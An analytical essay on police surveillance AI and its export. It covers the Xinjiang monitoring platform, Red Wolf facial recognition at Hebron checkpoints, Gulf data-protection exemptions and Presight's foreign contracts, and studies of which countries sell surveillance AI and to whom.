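Chinese police have gone furthest with AI in Xinjiang, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform merges records about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how it works. The organisation obtained a November 2017 copy of the platform's phone app for officials, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The investigators had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see the app's tasks for officials but not the records of real people.

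The process worked roughly as follows:

1. Officials collected personal details, from the colour of a person's car to their height in centimetres, and linked them to the person's national identity number. The platform also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use and visits to petrol stations.
2. The platform flagged behaviour that it treated as abnormal. Examples were using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than "normal", and leaving one's registered area without police permission. The app also listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp, and told officials to investigate relatives of people with a new phone number or foreign links.
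3. Officials visited or questioned the person and recorded the result. The app scored them on how well they completed these tasks, which gave them a reason to treat alerts seriously.
4. The authorities decided what to do with the person. Some went to prison or to a "political education" camp. Others were under house arrest, or could not enter public places or leave the country.

Human Rights Watch reported that detainees had no right to a lawyer and that some suffered torture. It also cited what it considered credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

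The Chinese government says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism, and points to real violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In a March 2019 white paper, it said the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and officials have described their systems as targeting terrorists "with precision". Parts of the app fit this account, because it told officials to look for violent videos and the families of suicide bombers. But much of what it flagged had no clear link to violence, such as avoiding one's front door, donating to a mosque or using too much electricity, which casts doubt on the claim of precision.

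Less is known about the platform's recent operation. Sania and colleagues, who relied mostly on sources they consulted in July and August 2025, list it among the systems that are still expanding. They found that the authorities had never published results from its pilot phase, whereas London's police and Moscow's metro had disclosed theirs. The 2017 list of triggers may have changed since.

The state tried surveillance on real people in Xinjiang with few limits, but it is less clear that the results spread elsewhere. Human Rights Watch found that the basic designs resembled systems that police were planning throughout China, but ideas also came to Xinjiang from elsewhere. National police projects to merge databases began around 2000, and the ministry later adopted "intelligence-led policing", a model pioneered by British police. Authorities also expanded systems or bought new ones for large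 events in other cities, such as the 2008 Olympics in Beijing and the 2016 G20 summit in Hangzhou. According to the American legal publication Lawfare, facial recognition that raises a "Uyghur alarm" is also used outside Xinjiang, though that does not show where the software was first tried.

Evidence of commercial gain is even harder to find. The platform's supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, which did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch. The supplier received public money and experience of merging very different records. But the platform used simple rules to select people, so its data were less useful for training than they would be to a facial recognition company. The two economic studies do not show whether companies gained from work in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues exclude provincial government contracts from their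 main analysis, and these account for almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. They found similar results when they left out Xinjiang, so the companies in their data gained from police work in the rest of China, whatever happened in Xinjiang.

### Checkpoints in the West Bank

In Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank, the Israeli army uses facial recognition to decide who may walk through a checkpoint. Amnesty International's May 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* describes a system called Red Wolf, which residents first noticed in 2022 at Checkpoint 56. The checkpoint has two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. It is in H2, the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron, where only Palestinian residents have to use such checkpoints. They need to pass through to reach work, school, shops and doctors.

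Red Wolf follows two earlier army systems, Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack, as Biometric Update noted. It compares each face with databases that contain only Palestinians, and adds faces to them. It then shows the soldier green to let the person go, yellow to stop them for questioning or red to arrest them, according to Infinity Compliance's *Facial recognition powers ‘automated apartheid’ in Israel*, which reports Amnesty's findings.

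If London's police watchlist system fails to recognise a passer-by, nothing happens to that person. But Eyad, a resident of Hebron, told Amnesty International that people there whose names are not in the database cannot pass through to their own homes. A failure to recognise someone in Hebron therefore harms the innocent. If the system failed on only 1% of scans, a resident who crossed twice a day would be refused about seven times a year, unless a soldier intervened.

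Amnesty says the system helps to maintain apartheid, which Israel denies. The army responded to the report by saying that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Israel does face attacks in the West Bank, and identity checks at checkpoints are not unusual in themselves. But in its response, the army did not explain why residents of the same streets face different rules, or how often the system is wrong.

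Some critics call the West Bank a testing ground, which is partly accurate. Jamal (2023), writing for the news site Mondoweiss, describes Hebron and East Jerusalem as "laboratories" for facial recognition, and Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2023), the press release for its report, calls Red Wolf experimental. The army did introduce a new tool on people who could not refuse it, but it did not choose Hebron for its convenient rules. It was there because of a military occupation that began in 1967, and it both controls Palestinians' movement and operates the cameras. The relevant difference in rules is between two groups of people in Hebron, so no vendor or army had to cross a border to benefit from it.

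The checkpoints would also have to produce something used elsewhere to count as a testing ground. Amnesty's findings on Red Wolf cover the army's use of it in Hebron and do not establish a sale abroad. The export data used for *AI-tocracy* include an Israeli company's sale to police in Brazil, but that sale concerned the investigation of drug smugglers, so it is not evidence that the checkpoints served as a testing ground.

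Red Wolf may not be a commercial product. Sania and colleagues report that the Israeli army developed in-house Lavender, a system that recommends military targets in Gaza. If the army also built Red Wolf, the experience would most likely spread through engineers who leave for private companies. That transfer would be real but very hard to document. *AI-tocracy* cites Israel's high-tech sector as an example of innovation supported by the military, but it offers no evidence about checkpoints.

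Amnesty said that Chinese and Dutch companies were implicated in the surveillance of Palestinians, which makes them foreign suppliers to the Israeli authorities rather than buyers of Israeli technology. They could still gain a reputation for technology proven in use, but a connection with these checkpoints would put off many buyers.

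## The Gulf states as buyers, test sites and resellers

The Gulf monarchies offer a more direct example of domestic surveillance work leading to exports than China or Israel. Hardly any of the Chinese companies that won police contracts went on to export, and nobody has shown that Israel sold the Hebron checkpoint system abroad. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have spent heavily on cameras and analysis software, much of it foreign. The Emirati company Presight now sells government platforms in countries from Kazakhstan to Angola, and tells investors that its work at home is the basis for those sales.

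### Data laws that exempt the police

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, including Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Its 2021 federal data protection law borrows heavily from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024). The law counts facial images as biometric data and forbids processing personal data without consent, subject to a list of exceptions.

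The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) does not cover the police. Article 2 excludes government data, government bodies that process personal data, and data held by security and judicial authorities. Article 4 also waives the consent requirement for anyone whose processing relates to security procedures, so a shopping centre probably does not need its customers' consent to pass footage to detectives.

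The law is less clear about police contractors. State ownership does not exempt a vendor, but article 2 does not settle whether data "held by" the police includes a copy on the vendor's own servers, which the vendor would want for training its next product.

The law also excludes companies in free zones, which are districts with separate business rules, if the zone has its own data protection rules. Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark personal data protection law* (2021) gives the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market as examples. The Dubai centre's 2020 law closely follows the EU model, and its own commissioner enforces it. Since 2023 the centre has also required companies to tell people when an autonomous system processes their data. Federal criminal law still applies in the centre, and Dubai's police patrol it.

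In Dubai, a person's rights over facial recognition depend on who scans her face and where. If a bank inside the financial centre does it, she can complain to the centre's commissioner. If a shop outside the centre does it, federal law requires her consent or one of the listed exceptions. If a police camera on the street checks her against a watchlist, neither the centre's law nor the federal law gives her any rights. New Orleans also had different rules for public and private use, but there the stricter rules applied to the police.

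Saudi Arabia does cover the police, and then releases them from the rules that would restrict them most. Its law came into effect on 14 September 2023, two years after the original decree, as Saudi Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Law and its executive regulations come into force* (2023) reported, and organisations had another year to comply. The text in MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), published by the investment ministry, treats biometric data as sensitive. A Saudi shop cannot justify face scans by its own business interests, because that ground excludes sensitive data. A public body acting for security purposes may:

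- process personal data without consent;
- collect it from someone other than the person concerned, and reuse data gathered for another purpose;
- refuse to show people what it holds about them;
- obtain data from other organisations without the person's agreement.

A public body must still check that data are accurate, collect no more than it needs and destroy what it no longer needs, and those articles have no exception for security. A police watchlist full of withdrawn warrants would seem to break the law. But according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025), the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) enforces the law. SDAIA also builds AI systems for the government, so it would have to investigate its own customers and sometimes its own software.

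Both countries therefore resemble China in restricting companies more than police.

### Cameras in Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Mecca and Doha

Dubai's police launched Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", in January 2018. The programme links cameras around the city and uses facial recognition to look for wanted people. The police credited it with 319 arrests in its first year, when it had about 5,000 cameras. Press reports later put the network at about 300,000 cameras. The arrest figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alerts or an estimate of how many of those arrests the police would have made anyway.

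Abu Dhabi switched on its own city-wide system, Falcon Eye, in 2016, four years before Israel and the UAE established diplomatic relations. Press investigations linked the system to AGT International, a Swiss-based company owned by the Israeli entrepreneur Mati Kochavi. The emirate now uses Presight's SafeCity platform, which it renewed in the second quarter of 2026, according to the August earnings call transcript from Presight (2026).

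The case for surveillance is strongest at the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, because crowding there has killed many people. A crush at nearby Mina in 2015 killed more than 2,400 by the Associated Press's count, though the official toll was 769. SDAIA and the interior ministry run a platform called Baseer that analyses camera images to estimate crowd density and spot bottlenecks. In 2025 AFP reported more than 15,000 cameras in and around Mecca.

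Identity checks at the Hajj, unlike crowd monitoring, are used to control who attends. Pilgrims need a permit and carry a digital identity card, and police turn back people who have neither. Safety is one argument for the checks. More than 1,300 pilgrims died in extreme heat in 2024, and the Saudi government said 83% of them had no permit, which usually meant no air-conditioned tent. But the checks also let the state decide who may take part in a religious duty.

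No crush on the scale of 2015 happened in the following decade. The software is at most part of the reason, since the Saudi authorities also changed schedules, routes and quotas.

Qatar ran the 2022 World Cup from a single command centre in Doha, connected to about 15,000 cameras across eight stadiums. Staff could use facial recognition on the stands. Visitors needed a digital fan card, which served as their entry permit to the country. Several European data protection authorities warned travellers about the official apps. The organisers' chief technology officer presented the centre to journalists as a new standard for running venues, which also helped to promote Qatar.

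None of these governments seems to have published an evaluation that counts false alerts, as France did after its Olympic trial. In the French trial, crowd density detection worked fairly well when the cameras were well placed, so similar software plausibly helps in Mecca. France banned facial recognition in the trial, so the results are not evidence for the claims about Oyoon or Doha.

### Presight's step from supplier to exporter

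Presight is a listed company majority-owned by G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Nair's *Presight AI Holding plans IPO & listing on Abu Dhabi Securities Exchange* reported before the flotation that Presight is incorporated in Abu Dhabi Global Market. Its own data handling therefore falls under that zone's rules rather than the federal law, although its main customers are government bodies outside the zone.

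Presight launched its AI-Policing Suite, which it called "home-grown" (Presight, 2025), at the World Police Summit in Dubai on 13 May 2025. One module detects traffic violations and another looks for anomalies in public places, according to Zawya's *Presight launches groundbreaking AI-Policing Suite at World Police Summit 2025* (2025). The suite also recognises patterns of behaviour and works in several languages, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight unveils AI-Policing Suite at Dubai summit*, which adds that the design can scale to "diverse jurisdictions". Presight evidently meant to export the suite from the start.

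The 2025 World Police Summit in Dubai was a good place to look for buyers. Security agencies, technology companies and universities signed 38 memoranda there, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai hosts World Police Summit 2025* (2025).

Presight also has an agreement to combine the suite with the experience of Abu Dhabi Police. Presight listed predictive analytics and "proactive crime prevention" among the aims in its announcement. Abu Dhabi Police gives the company a place to develop the product and a well-known customer to show to others.

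The company's foreign business has grown quickly. On 22 December 2025 Presight (2025) announced a contract with Albania's interior ministry covering 20 cities and 28 border points. Presight (2026) valued it at $114 million in its February earnings call. Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, is paying $190 million over six years, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight Q2 revenue jumps 36% to AED 713 million* (2026). Zawya's *Presight showcases Astana Smart City to President of Kazakhstan* describes the city's platform, which combines transport, infrastructure and public safety data. The company's 2023 annual report includes an older example, a public safety centre in the Maldives that Presight (2025) describes as "powered by Presight".

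The table adds projects and talks from the company's two calls, as well as its memorandum with Azerbaijan's state technology company, which TradeArabia reported in *AzInTelecom and Presight sign strategic collaboration* (2026).

| Place | What Presight supplies or hopes to supply | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | Smart city platform and command system, including borders | Contract signed in December 2025 |
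| Astana, Kazakhstan | Joined-up city platform, including public safety | In use |
| Almaty, Kazakhstan | City "operating system", including public safety | Memorandum and design work |
| Angola | National public safety system | First phase finished, second in advanced talks |
| Maldives | Public safety centre | Opened |
| Montenegro | Smart city infrastructure | Early work |
| Bosnia | Not stated | Preliminary talks |
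| Bahrain | AI for smart cities and public safety | Memorandum with a research centre |
| Azerbaijan | Not stated | Memorandum signed in November 2026 |

A memorandum is usually a statement of intent, so those with Almaty, Bahrain and Azerbaijan may never lead to sales, and the preliminary talks in Bosnia may not either. Presight also has work abroad with no obvious link to policing, such as health projects in Jordan. Finance Middle East reported an agreement to support Malaysia's government AI programme and preparations for a digital government project in Uganda.

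International sales made up 46% of Presight's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, up from 14.3% a year earlier, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight reports 48.8% year-on-year growth in first 9 months* (2025). The share was a little over a quarter in the second quarter of 2026, when domestic sales also grew strongly. These figures are a poor guide to surveillance sales, because Presight's energy subsidiary, AIQ, brings in nearly a third of group revenue and also has customers abroad.

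### Is work at home the selling point?

Presight's chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, told investors in February that the company's record in the UAE was "a unique foundation" for expansion abroad, and that in Kazakhstan it was using capabilities built in the UAE. In August he described its approach as "already proven at scale here in the UAE". The chief financial officer said that taking Emirati technology to global markets had been a pillar of the strategy since the company went public.

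Each foreign project then helps the company sell the next, an approach it calls "land and expand". Pramotedham said the Albanian contract had led to work in Montenegro and talks in Bosnia, and that the first phase in Angola was opening opportunities in central Africa.

This is better evidence than anything from China or the West Bank that products developed in permissive places are sold elsewhere, but it has gaps. Pramotedham was talking to shareholders, and the Albanian ministry may have signed for other reasons, such as price or Albania's relations with the UAE. It is also unclear how much of the software is the same. Kazakh companies are responsible for 60% of the Astana project, according to Channel Post MEA's *Presight Partners with City of Astana for AI-Powered Smart City Project*, so Presight can't simply have copied Abu Dhabi's system into another city.

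Presight's evidence for the word "proven" is that its main government clients at home all renewed their contracts. Renewal shows that a client wanted to keep the system, and perhaps that replacing it would have been difficult, but not how often the alerts were right. It is even weaker evidence when the national security adviser chairs the vendor's parent company, because the customer and the seller are hardly independent.

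Presight may help shape rules as well as sell products. Pramotedham said the company had agreed with the UAE cabinet's secretariat to develop an AI regulatory framework, which the government launched at Davos for the world to adopt. He described a "faster, more precise and more adaptive" legal system, which could mean rules for AI or the use of AI to write rules. If he meant rules for AI, Presight would be helping to set limits on the police software it sells.

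### Chinese and American suppliers

Gulf governments have bought from both sides of the US-China rivalry. In July 2019 SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, announced a regional research headquarters in Abu Dhabi. Three months later the US government put SenseTime on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs.

G42 had close ties to China, and American officials worried that advanced technology would leak there through the company. In January 2024 the chair of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the group. G42 had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

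American companies have since become more prominent. Microsoft is a partner in Presight's start-up programme, and in November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though these are not about policing (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). Chinese companies also remain. Dubai's taxi company, for example, runs driverless cars with Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies.

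US pressure on G42 worked because the group needed American chips. But US officials were mainly concerned with who could get the technology, not how the UAE's police used it. G42 changed suppliers, but people under police surveillance in the UAE got no new protection.

### Forum shopping, or just good customers?

Presight fails the first step of the three-part test for forum shopping because it is an Abu Dhabi company selling to its own government, so it did not choose the UAE over other places. It could still have gained from regulatory arbitrage if the UAE's exemptions gave it data or experience that it could not have had under stricter rules. Its executives talk about reputation and large government customers, which a vendor can also get under strict rules, and do not claim that the exemptions helped in this way.

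Foreign vendors did have a choice. SenseTime meets the first condition because it could have put its regional headquarters elsewhere. There is no good evidence for the second condition, that the rules influenced its decision, and Abu Dhabi was using financial support to attract technology companies at the time. There is also no evidence for the third, that SenseTime took a result from Abu Dhabi back to a stricter country.

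Presight's start-up programme is the clearest sign of outsiders coming to the UAE to test products. Start-ups in the first group ran tests with government bodies and won AED 15 million (about $4 million) of work. More than 370 companies from over 60 countries applied for the second group, and Presight chose 12. Their fields include AI security, infrastructure inspection and health care, but Presight did not mention policing. It offers them customers, investors and mentors, and advertises its "regulated environments" rather than freedom from rules.

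Money is a simpler explanation for much of this. Presight took AED 2.5 billion (about $680 million) in domestic orders in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The French interior ministry had committed less than €1 million to its whole video trial by January 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Presight's orders cover far more than cameras and include renewals of large national programmes. But a vendor choosing where to work would consider the difference in spending well before either country's data law.

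Gulf governments also buy police AI because they worry about terrorism, regional conflict and dissent, and the Hajj would need crowd control under any law. Qatar bought software for the World Cup and France for the Olympics, although their rules were very different. So a large event can also attract vendors to a country with strict rules.

Lax rules probably affect what vendors can sell in the Gulf more than whether they go there. Because of the limits on the French trial, Wintics could sell Paris little more than an alarm on a camera. A government exempt from its own data law can order a platform that combines data on faces, vehicles, borders and emergency calls, and the vendor learns how to build one.

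Albania and Greece will help show whether EU rules change the policing systems that Gulf companies export. Albania, a candidate for EU membership, adopted a data protection law modelled on the EU's in 2024 and would have to apply the AI Act if it joined. Greece already has to, and G42 signed initial agreements there in October 2026 that include smart cities (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*). If the systems installed in those countries leave out functions that Abu Dhabi's police use, the stricter rules will have changed the product. If they include all of those functions, the Gulf will have supplied Europe with a kind of policing platform that few European vendors had the chance to develop at home.

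## Who exports surveillance AI and to whom

Presight's contracts show a company in one permissive country turning domestic police work into exports, but they don't show whether permissive countries sell more than others. That requires a count of sales from all countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest count so far, with 1,636 sales of surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021, from sellers in 36 countries to buyers in 136. The count ends before Presight won the contracts described above, so it leaves out the Gulf's main exporter.

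### Counting a trade that buyers rarely disclose

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the researchers built their list from documents, starting with the index of AI surveillance that Feldstein published in 2019 and updated in 2022. The index records which governments have facial recognition, "smart" or "safe" city networks, data-driven policing or social media monitoring, but not how much their police use these tools. Business Recorder pointed out that the index also does not separate legitimate public safety tools from spying on opponents. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argued that the 2019 edition understated the reach of Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker.

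For the trade count, the useful part of the index was its bibliography of 1,300 sources.

1. Software extracted the text of each source and picked out the seller's country, the buyer's country, the company and the year.
2. Research assistants checked the results and confirmed that 313 sources described a real deal.
3. The researchers repeated the search on the websites and press coverage of every company in the index, which added more than 15,000 sources.
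4. They did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database, in case the index had favoured certain companies.

To see how many deals the software missed, the researchers reread 206 rejected documents about Google and found two genuine deals.

This method finds only announced sales. Companies do announce sales to governments with poor human rights records, and Beraja and colleagues reproduce an American press release about Kuwait and a Chinese one about Saudi Arabia. The list also counts deals rather than money, so a camera system for one bridge counts the same as a national police network. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for the rest.

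### China's lead and its customers

China had 250 deals and the United States 215, and about 85% of all deals came from countries other than China. China had a larger lead in the number of countries it sold to. Among the 100 biggest economies, it sold to 83 and the United States to 57. In smart city systems, which governments buy to watch public places, Germany came second with 124 deals to China's 158. One German sale was to China, where Bosch equipped the bridge that joins Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

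The table gives the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 biggest economies. The researchers classed a country as a mature democracy if it scored at least 7 on the Polity scale, which rates political systems from −10 to 10.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All others | 14.2 | 5.5 |
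| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many surveillance AI systems as other countries, partly because they are richer. China's share of deals was nearly three times as high in the other countries as in mature democracies, but sellers that were neither Chinese nor American still made about two-thirds of the deals there.

Because China exports so much in general, one study compared its surveillance AI exports with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robotics and genomics products. After allowing for the buyer's income and distance from China, the study found that autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China than those other exports would predict. The plausible range is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. No other Chinese frontier technology showed this pattern,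 and the estimate for American surveillance AI was close to zero.

One possible reason is that American companies left these customers to China. IBM, Microsoft and Google all adopted policies that ban some sales based on the type of regime or customer. But they were only three of the 23 American companies in the data, and the first policy came in 2018. Before then, China's exports already tilted towards these customers, though less strongly, and American sales leaned even more towards mature democracies than they did later.

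The "all others" row includes some well-known exporters. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, list Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries, and describe American companies as particularly important suppliers of the underlying hardware. IBM has sold monitoring tools to eleven governments, including Egypt's, according to a paper hosted by the University of Oxford. Canada's Sandvine sold Pakistan an $18.5 million system to monitor internet traffic. European and American vendors have also sold surveillance tools to China, and Feldstein reports that some of these tools reached an organisation in Xinjiang.

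Wealthy buyers often deliberately mix suppliers. According to Feldstein, Saudi Arabia hired the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to build safe cities, and bought facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE. Poorer buyers also mix suppliers to some extent. The Institute of Development Studies' *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* describes an earlier study, which found that companies from the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Israel supplied surveillance technology to five African governments. That study included the interception of phone and internet traffic, where Western and Israeli companies are strong, while Chinese companies dominate camera networks.

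### Purchases in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. They found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases of American AI or in China's other advanced exports.

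They read this as a sign that unrest causes purchases, since purchases were not already rising beforehand. This is the nearest thing to a causal finding in the paper, but it is fragile. The estimates are close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and some just miss it. The data are annual, so a contract signed in February counts as a response to protests the following November. "Unrest" also covers twelve kinds of event in the GDELT news database, including investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots. Imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern while Chinese investment in infrastructure did not, which makes it less likely that unrest merely coincided with a general increase in Chinese business.

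The findings about institutions are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared the quality of elections in the mid-2000s and around 2020, using an index of whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors attended. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The researchers suggest that a government set on tightening its control both buys cameras and weakens elections.

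American sales support that reading. The estimated decline was at least as large in autocracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, though the estimate is less precise. Either the technology has the same effect whoever sells it, or governments that are tightening control buy from anyone willing to sell.

The paper's most striking comparison has the weakest statistical support. Of the 21 countries with above-median Chinese imports during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with lower imports. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

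### What comes in a safe city package

A safe city system connects street cameras to a police command centre, usually with software that recognises faces or number plates. Estimates of how many Huawei has sold depend on what counts as one. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 73 agreements in 52 countries, based on public sources. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter) cites a figure of 700 cities in more than 100 countries by 2019. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) counts only full policing platforms and excludes cities that had simply bought Hikvision cameras.

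The best recent evidence comes from Africa. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study of eleven African countries that had together spent at least $2 billion on AI surveillance systems. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 a head, against about $2 in Nigeria. The total is certainly too low, because much spending is secret and two of the eleven countries had no figures. The study is also hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier *Safety and regulating risks*, which put Zambia's spending above $250 million, more than Kenya's.

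Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the 2026 study, said in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that the supplier usually provides cameras, software, data analysis, training and continuing technical support, often with a loan from a Chinese state-linked bank. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives a typical example, in which China Eximbank lends $250 million on condition that the buyer takes cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Nigeria paid 15% of the cost of its national police system from its own budget and borrowed the other 85% (Onyeagoro, 2026).

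A loan like that changes the comparison between suppliers. Suppose a Western company quotes $100 million without financing, and a Chinese company quotes $70 million with a loan covering 85% of the price. The buyer needs $100 million this year for the Western system and $10.5 million for the Chinese one. It must repay the loan later, with interest, but another government may be in office by then.

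Once the system is running, several things make it hard to change supplier:

- **Finance.** A tied loan settles the choice of equipment, so there may be no competing bid to return to.
- **Compatibility.** Specialist Chinese companies design their cameras and recognition software to work on Huawei's infrastructure. A buyer who drops Huawei may have to replace those too.
- **Maintenance.** Wakabi says buyers come to depend on outside vendors for repairs, management and upgrades.
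- **Secrecy.** Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police and the national telecoms company to plead confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions, according to Carter and Carter.

Training also ties police to the exporting country, though more loosely, because officers learn one supplier's system and one country's way of policing. *China’s Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) treats such courses as part of Beijing's strategy to remake global security. Its data cover 900 programmes in at least 138 countries since 2000, according to the Strauss Center's *Chestnut Greitens Releases Report on China’s Foreign Policy Training* (2025). By most counts, far fewer countries have bought a full Huawei platform, so police without one must have received much of the training.

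Buyers could reduce their dependence through better contracts. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that the African study recommends terms that protect the buyer's control of its data and limit sharing it outside the country. But a government that needs the loan is in a poor position to insist on such terms.

There is little evidence that the packages reduce crime. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. CSIS found that Kenya's police had reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and that by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein spoke to in the Philippines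 described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater".

### Does China export authoritarianism?

There is better evidence that China's sales of surveillance AI strengthen governments that are already authoritarian, whatever Beijing intends, than that Beijing uses the sales to spread its own way of governing. Critics who say that China exports authoritarianism may mean either.

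Beijing does have political aims. Greitens (2025) told a US congressional commission that China promotes an approach to security centred on protecting the regime, and that surveillance technology and police training are practical tools for it. The Strauss Center's *China Sells Its ‘Peaceful China’ Security Strategy to the World* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which Greitens argued that showing off these tools lets Beijing present its surveillance state as a public good. Chinese companies can still sell to any paying customer, even if the government has these aims.

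Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017 to test what drives the sales. Populous and poorer countries received more, as did countries that already had Chinese aid. After accounting for such factors, they found that autocracies were no more likely to receive a project than democracies, and countries with recent coup attempts were no more likely than stable ones. CSIS similarly found that a country's income predicted safe city purchases about as well as its freedom rating.

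These results seem to contradict the 22-point tilt towards autocracies because the two studies cover different goods. About 90% of the Huawei money went on communications, including ordinary phone and internet networks, which every kind of government wants. Facial recognition is a narrower product that appeals more obviously to a government that fears its citizens. The studies' findings on aid also differ, as aid made no difference to purchases of surveillance AI in Beraja and colleagues' data. The Huawei result is less informative on this point because its projects come from a database of Chinese development finance, so some link with aid is to be expected.

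The Huawei study is stronger on what happened after the purchase. For each country that received a project, Carter and Carter built a forecast from countries that had not, fitted to the recipient's own record in earlier years, and measured how far the recipient departed from it. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each increased by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. They found no clear effect in democracies. General growth in internet and phone connections did not have the same effect in autocracies, which suggests that the increases came from something particular to the Huawei projects.

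The measures come from expert ratings, and experts may rate a country as more repressive because they know it has bought Chinese equipment. The researchers checked for this by testing whether Chinese aid and arms had a similar effect on the ratings, and found that they did not. A bigger limit for police AI is that all four measures concern the internet, so the study provides much more evidence on how autocracies used Chinese networks than on how their police used cameras.

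According to press investigations that Carter and Carter cite, Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of opposition leader Bobi Wine in 2018 and asked Huawei engineers to help them use it. The engineers, who shared an office with the police, reportedly helped intercept his messages and track his location. Huawei has denied such allegations. If the reports are right, Huawei did more than sell technology, though the Ugandan police chose the target.

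Those who stress demand point out that governments have their own reasons to buy. Feldstein notes that Kenya, India, Pakistan and Iraq face terrorism, insurgency or large refugee inflows, and that a country may also buy because a rival has done so. The timing of purchases in years of unrest also supports this view, although those buyers evidently wanted control. Security explains less of the buying in Zambia and Senegal, which spent heavily without facing a serious terrorist threat.

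Demand does not fully explain these exports either. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) finds that African leaders choose Chinese systems because they are available, affordable and seem to meet real needs, but warns against romanticising that choice. A finance ministry with only one offer of credit has less freedom than "demand" implies. Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022), a companion paper on the supply side, describes how Chinese strategy and local politics interact.

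Governments that want to watch their opponents would look for surveillance tools even without Chinese help, and American and European companies have sold to some of them. Chinese credit and engineers let poorer governments buy sooner and on a larger scale than they could otherwise afford. The same equipment seems to do less harm where courts, journalists and civil society are strong. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, prosecutors raided the presidential offices after the president quietly set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data, and the government closed the unit.

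### Do lax rules at home help exporters?

China's police face few limits and its companies sell the most surveillance AI, which is consistent with the idea that lax rules at home help exporters. Three other explanations would also account for China's lead.

Chinese AI companies receive generous state support, and their buyers get cheap loans. Beraja and colleagues say they lack the data to test whether Beijing subsidises exports to autocracies in particular.

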